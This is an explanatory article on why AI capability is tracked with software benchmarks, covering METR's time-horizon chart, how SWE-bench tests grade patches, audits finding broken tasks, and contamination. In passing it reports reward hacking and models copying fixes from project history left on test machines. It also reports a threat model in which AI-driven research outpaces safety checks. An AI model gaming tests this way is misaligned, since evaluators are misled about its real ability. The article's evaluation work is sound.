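# Why software engineering tasks are used to track AI capability

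## What is being measured, and the reasons given for choosing software

Researchers track the progress of artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows different AI systems to be compared on the same work. Benchmarks exist for legal questions, mathematics and summarising text, but several of those that people cite most often as evidence of how fast AI is improving consist almost entirely of programming tasks. Critics, and some of the people who build these benchmarks, doubt how much can be learned from the results about AI outside programming.

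The best-known case is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models from the leading companies. The chart plots each model's release date against its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR predicts the model will complete successfully half the time. The trend is exponential. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes investors and AI researchers poring over the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. Optimists take it as a sign that machines with most human skills are close, while people worried about AI safety take it as a warning. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes the chart as an assessment of software development, then a few lines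 later reports METR's finding as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The chart has also reached policy, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

The tasks behind the chart come mostly from programming and AI research, though many people read it as a gauge of AI in general. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the chart, changed their paper's title from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, co-author Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph". This raises the questions of why the measure relies on one kind of work and whether the reasons for that are good.

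### Benchmarks, agents and saturation

David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, described the usual life of a benchmark in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview published in January 2026. Models do badly on a new benchmark, but scores climb as developers improve them. The benchmark eventually reaches saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Saturation can come well below 100%, because some questions contain errors that would lose even a perfect system marks. Rein called this limit a "noise ceiling". He had worked on GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly doctoral level, and considered it mostly saturated by the time of the interview.

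Saturation makes it difficult to compare models over many years. A typical benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so comparing a model from 2017 with one from 2025 requires two different benchmarks and a rough judgment of how much harder the later one is. METR wanted a single scale that could span many years, but its own tasks have run into the same problem. In January 2026, it enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

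Most of the systems now being tested are agents. An agent is an AI model that is given tools and run in a loop. It reads its instructions and the state of the computer, reasons about what to do, takes an action such as running a command, gets the result and acts again. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop is called the scaffold. The task environment is the computer setup in which the agent works, including the files and programs the task requires.

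Kwa and colleagues explain that a task in HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), the largest of the three collections that METR first used, has three parts: instructions, which run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs; starter resources, typically code, data and documentation; and a scoring function, which is code that scores the task automatically by returning a number between 0 and 1. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks in the same environment as the agents, and their times and success rates form the human baseline. METR keeps most of the tasks private to avoid contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. It also checks runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task.

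### Three tasks, and what "software" covers

The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds. One of them asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. It is one of 66 single-step questions that METR wrote to measure old, weak models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gets this question right. GPT-2 cannot use tools, and Rein said that it fails completely inside an agent loop, but a tester can give it the question and check which option it gives the highest probability.

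As an example of a medium-length task, Rein described processing a small data file, of perhaps 50 or 100 rows, with a script of 20 or 30 lines. An experienced data scientist might need a few minutes, and someone more junior 15 to 30 minutes. Working backwards from the trend, Rein roughly guessed that models began to manage such tasks around the time of GPT-4, in 2023.

One of the longest tasks in the original collection comes from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. The agent receives a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments, have been scrambled into an order the agent does not know. It has to restore as much of the model's original performance as it can, for instance by looking for traces of the old order in the numbers or by training the model further. The score is log(loss − 1.5), where loss is the repaired model's prediction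 error on held-out web text, and lower is better. Kwa and colleagues rate the task at eight hours and count an agent's attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

"Software tasks" is a loose label that covers software engineering proper, machine learning engineering, cybersecurity and data analysis. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, aiming for a thirtyfold gain without changing what the program does. A cybersecurity task is to find two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm that condenses any file into a short code. A nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A few tasks involve no programming, such as looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. An agent can do every HCAST task by typing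 text into a command line, and most don't require interpreting images.

The label also covers less than a software engineer's whole job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. They don't require an agent to deal with other people, and few penalize a single mistake. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a hostile review of the method, calls the tasks "contrived, unrealistic", while granting that METR has been open about this. Whether the tasks represent software work is a separate question from whether software work represents everything else, so resolving one objection would not necessarily resolve the other.

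### The reasons METR gives, and one it does not

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked Rein why the tasks were all so close to programming. Rein began with the threats that METR studies, chiefly that AI systems could come to do most of the work of improving AI, after which progress might accelerate sharply. Better AI takes computing power, data and skilled labour, and AI systems could supply the labour. One company might then pull far ahead, or a developer's safety checks might stop working without anyone having time to notice. Rein allowed that shortages of computing power or data might slow this process. But skill at software engineering and machine learning research is a large input to it, so METR wants to measure that skill whatever it implies about other fields. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),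 also presents its results as evidence relevant to the acceleration of AI research.

Rein also said that AI developers concentrate on these fields, so METR is measuring something close to what they are trying to achieve. He raised the objection that if models are much worse at everything developers neglect, this measure will overestimate AI, and he thought this was "basically a legitimate concern". He replied that if the methods that work on code are general, applying them to other fields may be relatively easy and take only ordinary commercial effort. When Filan later tried to recall the reasons for choosing software, Rein called the one about developers' focus "the sketchiest" and said that the other two were probably the biggest.

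The remaining reason is that software tasks are easier to measure. METR's staff are software engineers, and a program can often verify the result of a software task, whereas it is very hard to write code that checks whether a short story is good. Testing a single model takes about a thousand runs, and without automatic checking a human grader would have to read the outcome of each one. Even so, Rein put the cost of the human baselines for the main set of tasks at somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and said that creating the tasks cost more.

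Rein's list does not include economic value, but other benchmark builders stress it. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the hiring site Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. Its builders ask in their title whether AI models could earn that money. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point when they criticise existing benchmarks for often using artificial tasks instead of economically valuable ones. However, the payments do not show that software is a representative sample of paid work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations of the US labour market. It found that agent development is skewed towards programming and poorly matches where people work and where economic value lies.

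### The case in four premises

Put together, these reasons make an argument that can be stated as follows.

1. A program can grade software tasks automatically, cheaply and with few wrong verdicts, which is not true of most other skilled work.
2. Software work is worth a great deal of money, so AI systems that succeed at it will have large economic effects.
3. AI developers train their models harder on software than on almost any other kind of work, so software tasks show how far current methods can reach.
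4. Skill at software and machine learning engineering is a large part of what an AI system would need in order to speed up AI research, and people have strong reasons to want early warning of that.

Conclusion: anyone who wants to track AI capability should build the main measures out of software tasks.

The premises together support the conclusion but do not strictly entail it, so someone could accept all four and still want half the tasks to come from elsewhere. How much each premise counts depends on the purpose. An organisation worried about runaway AI research could argue from premises 1 and 4 alone, whereas an economist studying employment would care far more about premise 2.

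Premises 1 and 3 are linked in a way that weakens the argument. Developers now improve their models partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward when a program confirms that the result is right. Developers can therefore train on any task that a benchmark can grade automatically. Automatic grading makes software convenient to measure, but it may also make software the area where models look best. Writing for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors concluded that to make gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic training settings than the AI companies do, "which is hard".

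Filan pointed out a gap in premise 4. If improving AI takes five different abilities, a system with only four of them is in a very different position from a system with all five, but a benchmark that covers only those four could not distinguish the two. Rein agreed that this was a fair worry. He hoped that performance on a varied enough set of tasks would correlate with the abilities the set left out, but METR had not yet tried predicting results on a deliberately different set.

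### Three claims that readers run together

Much of the argument over METR's chart comes from treating three separate claims as one.

The most modest claim is that software is a good place to measure AI. It rests mostly on premise 1. The same claim could be true of a skill that hardly matters. Filan mentioned the board game Go, where competition between players yields very good ratings of ability, though the game has little economic importance.

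A different claim is that software skill matters in itself. This claim rests on premises 2 and 4, neither of which depends on what AI can do in other fields. A system that could write software and train models but was useless at everything else might still change the software business and the pace of AI research.

The broadest claim is that software skill indicates general ability. Many people read the chart this way, but the four premises give the claim little support. Premise 3 comes closest to supporting it, but only on Rein's condition that the training methods are general. METR says on its website that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do all the intellectual tasks that a person new to the work could do in two hours, and that it expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues likewise confine their forecasts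 to software, although they add that past correlations between different areas of AI performance make some wider ability likely.

Critics usually object to this broad reading. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the graph is about software development and "Not general intelligence". He is right, but his objection doesn't affect the two narrower claims. The limitation also isn't unique to software. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure of AI captures something related to capability but not identical to it. A chart built from legal or medical tasks would need the same evidence before anyone could read it as a chart of AI in general.

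## How programs check programs, and how the checks fail

The first premise in the case for software tasks is that a program, such as a set of tests that the submitted code must pass, can grade them cheaply and with few wrong verdicts. This premise is easier to check than the other three because anyone who has the grading programs can read them and run them again. Several groups did that in 2026 with two of the most widely used coding benchmarks. They found much better support for the claim that grading is automatic and cheap than for the claim that it gives few wrong verdicts.

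### What a task needs before a program can grade it

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the days between two dates. The grader runs the function on pairs of dates and compares its results with the known answers. Programmers call a small check like this a unit test. Software projects often contain hundreds of them, because developers want to know immediately when a change breaks something. A benchmark builder can therefore often reuse existing tests.

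One condition for a useful verdict is a reproducible environment, in which the same code gets the same verdict on every run and every computer. Programs depend on particular versions of other programs, so a test that passed in 2021 may fail today for reasons unrelated to the code it checks. Builders therefore usually pack each task into a container, a sealed copy of the software it needs, but this doesn't always work. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in one well-known benchmark because they don't run reliably on its systems, in some cases because a test needs network access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so scores published under the benchmark's name don't all cover the same tasks.

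The instructions also have to specify the goal. If the instructions for the date function don't state whether to count both end dates, two competent programmers can write functions whose answers differ by one, and the test will fail one of them.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one. A test can accept wrong code, an error called a false acceptance, because it covers only some inputs. For example, a function that mishandles leap years will pass if none of the tested dates falls near the end of February. The opposite error, a false rejection, happens when a test depends on a detail that has nothing to do with whether the code works.

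Finally, each check has to use little computer time, because testing a model takes many runs. Unit tests take only seconds or minutes.

A summary of a news article is hard for a program to check. The program can count the words or measure how many also appear in a summary written by a person. But a good summary may share few words with the person's version, while one that wrongly swaps the buyer and the seller may share all of them. For a short story, even the goal is unclear, since two good editors can disagree about whether it succeeds. Code is easier to check because much of what people want from it is behaviour, which a program can test by running the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to use coding tasks in benchmarks, which need problems that are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to verify.

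### One SWE-bench item, step by step

Earlier coding benchmarks were mostly small, self-contained exercises. HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 handwritten problems, most of which can be solved in a few lines of code. Jimenez and colleagues wanted problems from real projects, so they took them from GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. A repository contains a project's code and its history. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue, and a developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers may merge into the code.

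One item comes from an issue in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The function that checks a visitor's username and password wasted time by querying the database even when there was no username to look up. Django's developers fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.

To turn this into a benchmark task, the builders took the version of the repository from just before the fix. The AI system receives that version and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the tests that will grade its patch. It has to find the code that needs changing and write the patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

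The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the real fix. For the Django issue, such a test could call the function without a username and count the database queries. Regression tests pass before and after the real fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything else. The system solves the task only if every test in both groups passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks solved.

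The Django fix is smaller than most. On average, an issue in SWE-bench is 195 words long, the codebase has about 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, and the developers' fix changes about 33 lines. The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour, but in 60% of tasks only one test directly checks whether the problem is fixed.

Building such tasks also took little work, because nobody had to write new tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and discarded any case where no test went from failing to passing or where the software would not install. That left 2,294 tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

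The weakness of this method is that the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix they already had, so they had no reason to allow for other fixes that would have worked equally well.

### Checking weeks of work

A two-line fix is quick to write and check, but for most human work, checking takes more effort as tasks grow. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR announced in April (Rein, 2026) and released in full in June, avoids this by having agents rebuild programs that already exist.

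The agent must write a program that prints exactly the same output as the original on every test. It has no internet access and can't see the original source code, but it can run the original program on any input and read the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent so that it can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. The grader runs the finished code on a separate system without the original, so the new program can't call the old one.

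Checking stays easy because the original program provides the answers. To add a test, the builders run the original on a new input and record what it prints. Each of the 25 programs has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the grader compares the new program's output with the recorded text. This takes about the same effort whether the new program took an hour or a month to write.

One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, probably nearly all for the agent's work. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex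 tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

The gotree result also shows that exact tests can fail a program that is almost entirely correct. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so they failed. Epoch AI nevertheless considers them near-perfect and presents gotree as a success. That is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of human judgement that automatic scoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

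The method only works when there is a finished program to copy. An existing program is a far more complete specification than engineers usually get, and much of the difficulty of ordinary software work is deciding what the program should do. Most of the programs are also public, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did seem to remember. Epoch AI thinks memorisation does not explain most of the results, but cannot rule out that it helped.

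Meta's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, applies the same idea to 200 programs, including the database SQLite. An AI agent wrote the benchmark's tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes 50 tasks built on the same idea, with extra controls for duplicated tests, unreliable environments, unfair requirements and openings for cheating. The tests therefore still need inspection even when the source of answers is perfect.

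### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found flaws in SWE-bench. Some tests were too specific, some issues were too vague, and some tests passed or failed depending on the computer. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers looking at each, and in August 2024 released 500 that passed the review as a new benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems, and developers then routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models.

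Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark were responsible, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as posed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected working solutions because of details in how the code was written. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't include. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

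An example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of how the parts of a codebase fit together. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers write to mark a value as text, a number or something else, and asked for them to appear in the diagram. The developer who fixed the problem happened to write a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The tests begin by importing `get_annotation` from a particular file.

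The test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task. An agent that names its function `read_type_hint`, or adds no new function, may produce exactly the diagram the user wanted. But Python stops with an error at the import line, before comparing any diagrams, and the grader records a failure. The agent can pass only by guessing the name or by having seen it before.

The wide tests often result from developers making several changes at once. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the missing root correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

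The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them, a group that probably has a higher share of broken problems than the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If the rest were sound, a system that solved all of them and none of the broken ones would score about 84%, roughly three points above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

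OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so the audit could find many false rejections but few false acceptances, where the tests pass code that does not properly solve the problem. Researchers at METR studied false acceptances by asking project maintainers whether they would accept patches that had passed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), published two weeks after the audit, assumed for its main analysis that the benchmark never rejects a good patch, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's findings.

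### Contamination

Even an accurate test has little value if the model has already seen the answer. SWE-bench's problems, fixes and discussions are all public, and AI developers train their models on large amounts of public code. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing models' results on problems from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But the models solved so few problems that a modest effect would have been hard to see.

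OpenAI's audit found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve as posed. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for. The model mentioned the parameter anyway in its written reasoning and recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

OpenAI then built an automated system to probe three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for knowledge of each problem, and staff reviewed the most serious cases. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 produced the two-line fix to Django's login function described above. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a fix in an astronomy library and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of another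 change. These results show that contamination exists, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

Contamination makes the flawed tests worse by turning the narrow ones into tests of memory. A model that remembers Pylint's code will call its function `get_annotation` and pass, while an equally skilled model that has never seen the code will probably fail. Scores can therefore rise higher than skill alone could take them. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *SWE-bench Pro*, a running comparison of scores by Morph, which sells AI coding tools. A model with that score fails about 25 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged flawed. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about a project's habits, but probably not all of them.

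The problem is older than SWE-bench. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who in 2024 compared models' performance on problems from HumanEval and a similar benchmark. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the models' training data.

### SWE-Bench Pro and a second audit

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. The new benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and its builders had tried to prevent most of the faults OpenAI described.

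To reduce contamination, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* partly from public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes work built on the code to share that work on the same terms. They expected this legal risk to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups. The public set has 731 problems, the startup code supplied 276, and they held back another 858 to check later for overfitting. To make the tasks harder, they dropped fixes of ten lines or fewer, and the remaining fixes average 107 lines across four files. Engineers built the environments by hand, ran the tests several times to catch unstable ones, and removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

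Deng and colleagues also addressed the Pylint problem by giving each task a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. This makes grading fairer, but they acknowledge that with so much detail, the tasks test whether a model can carry out a specified change much more than whether it can work out what an unclear request means.

In the original results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of those from the startups. Some of that gap may come from contamination, but the private code may also be harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes. OpenAI's probes found some memorised material from SWE-Bench Pro as well, though less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

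The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random problems, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task was to let people register on a discussion site with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplied an email address, so a patch that still required one could pass. In another task, the tests reject a correct solution. The project's developers had once written an "is not one of" check that did the same as "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before they noticed.

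In May, Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, used an AI model to judge solutions to 30 of the tasks. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that Datacurve put false acceptances at 8.5% and false rejections at 24%, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% on its own benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* puts the combined errors at roughly a third of all verdicts. Datacurve had an obvious interest in the result, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

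OpenAI's own audit followed in July. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public problems and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged problems in two ways. In one, AI agents ran tests and studied failed attempts in each task's original environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming a view before they saw the automated analysis, and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public set was broken and withdrew the recommendation OpenAI had made five months earlier.

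| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | at least 6 | 5 |
| Tasks judged flawed | about 82 | 249 (200 in the agent review) |
| Share of the whole set | about 16% | 34% (27% in the agent review) |

The two shares are not strictly comparable because the July filter covered every task and could also catch lenient tests. OpenAI sorted the faults into overly strict tests, vague instructions, tests that check too little, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case where the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

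These faults can raise or lower scores, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for them. The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so even on the lower count of broken tasks, it must pass at least 56 of them. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but in the agent review, they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks. Some models had also copied fixes from the project history left on the test computer, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June after discovering this.

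OpenAI had something to gain from the benchmark's decline. The Decoder notes that the company's coding product, Codex, scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro with GPT-5.5, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Months earlier, though, the LessWrong audit had reached a conclusion similar to OpenAI's. A commenter there who checked the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and said that Scale AI had not replied when told about it.

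Scale AI does not appear to have answered OpenAI's audit point by point. According to Morph, Scale released a second version of the benchmark on September 22 with 642 validated public tasks, 89 fewer than before. If Scale added no new tasks, it removed fewer than half of those that OpenAI's agent review had classed as broken, though it may have repaired others. Comparing the new version with a list of the broken tasks would settle this, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not say which tasks it considered broken. Ganhotra wants benchmark scores to come with an audit trail that includes the faults found, any unstated requirements, the checks for leaked answers and a separate score on the cleaner tasks.

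### Cheap to run, costly to get right

Running these tests costs very little, but making them trustworthy has taken a great deal of skilled labour. Before SWE-bench Verified was released, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, which comes to about 5,100 reviews. The February audit added at least 828 reviews and the July audit 1,430. Even so, OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark. Builders who want to avoid these faults from the start tend to make small benchmarks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks whose builders had reviewers try to defeat the tests, has only 20 tasks. Similarly, David Rein has said that METR spent more on creating its tasks than on paying people to attempt them.

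Automatic grading therefore produces few wrong verdicts when the builders have a complete specification, as in MirrorCode, or have paid experts to write the tests and try to break them. It produces more when the builders collect tests from public projects and assume that these will correctly grade solutions the original developers never considered.

Wrong verdicts matter less for tracking long-term progress than for comparing the leading models. The rise from Claude 2's 1.96% in 2023 to more than 80% on the cleaned-up subset is far too large for bad tests to explain. Near the top of the scale, however, a few points separate the leading models and many of the remaining unsolved tasks are flawed, so wrong verdicts can change the ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus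 4.8. Scores also depend on the scaffold, which is the software around the model. Morph reports that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-Bench Pro with its developer's scaffold and 41.0% with Scale AI's.

Checking the tests themselves may become easier. OpenAI's agents found most of the broken tasks that its engineers found, and the company says AI models can now inspect tests on a scale that used to be impractical. However, the agents were more lenient than the engineers. They missed more than half of the tasks in which the engineers considered the main problem to be weak tests, which make models look better than they are.

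Other kinds of work often have no inexpensive way to check results automatically. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, relies on experts to write the tasks privately and trained reviewers to grade the results as a whole, a process OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. Reviewers also make mistakes, and theirs are harder to trace than those of an automated test. When a test wrongly fails a patch to Pylint, anyone can open the test file and find the import line that caused the failure.

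## Human working time as a scale of difficulty

A passing test shows that a model solved a task but not how hard the task was, which researchers need to know to compare models across years. Software tasks range from choosing the right file, which takes seconds, to projects that take weeks, and researchers can time skilled people doing them. If working time is a good guide to difficulty, one scale can cover both GPT-2 and the agents of 2026.

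Kwa and colleagues credit the idea to Richard Ngo, who proposed in 2023, before METR's work, to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the length of task it can handle. A "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours for the same task. METR's statistical method comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Both estimates are normally in arbitrary units. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR's key idea is to tie the scale to human time, so that a model's ability is measured in minutes or hours.

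### Timing people

HCAST supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, and these take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. GPT-3 scored zero on both sets, so METR could not use them to place the oldest models on the scale. It therefore wrote the other 66 tasks, a set of single-step questions called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) that take a person one to 30 seconds each. The questions include which team should investigate an alert and which word completes a line of code. GPT-2 answers 40% of them correctly and GPT-3 answers 65%.

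For HCAST, METR hired contractors with about five years' experience on average. It recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR staff answered the SWAA questions on a purpose-built web page, because the usual setup adds seconds of delay, which is too much when timing a two-second task. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

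METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because human times tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, estimated in a January 2026 piece for METR that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

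Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR excluded the failures partly because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, and because the pay scheme rewarded them for abandoning a hard task and starting another. But this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed longest are left out of the average. When METR applied its own method to the contractors, it got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although it was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low.

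The scale also depends on who does the work. METR gave five real issues from one of its own code repositories to both contractors and the repository's maintainers. On the issues that both groups attempted, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR's benchmark tasks need less background knowledge than these issues did, so the gap is probably smaller on those tasks. Still, a two-hour task on METR's scale takes two hours for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire, and may take someone who knows the code much less time.

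### From success rates to a time horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six in later ones. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is a slope that sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings it takes to get from t to h. When h equals t, the difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability of success is one half.

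Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is one doubling beyond the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. An eight-hour task is two doublings beyond, which gives 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. The rate for a one-hour task is about 65%. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, and a model with a two-hour horizon still fails many tasks that take a person 30 minutes.

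The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so b times the number of doublings below two hours must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With b = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes. These numbers are close to METR's original figures for GPT-5, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.56.

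Across the models in the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate. The similar rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because both of a model's horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has two adjustable parameters. Kwa points out that if a model improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

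METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so nine crossword puzzles count as much as three unrelated tasks.

### How fast the horizon has grown

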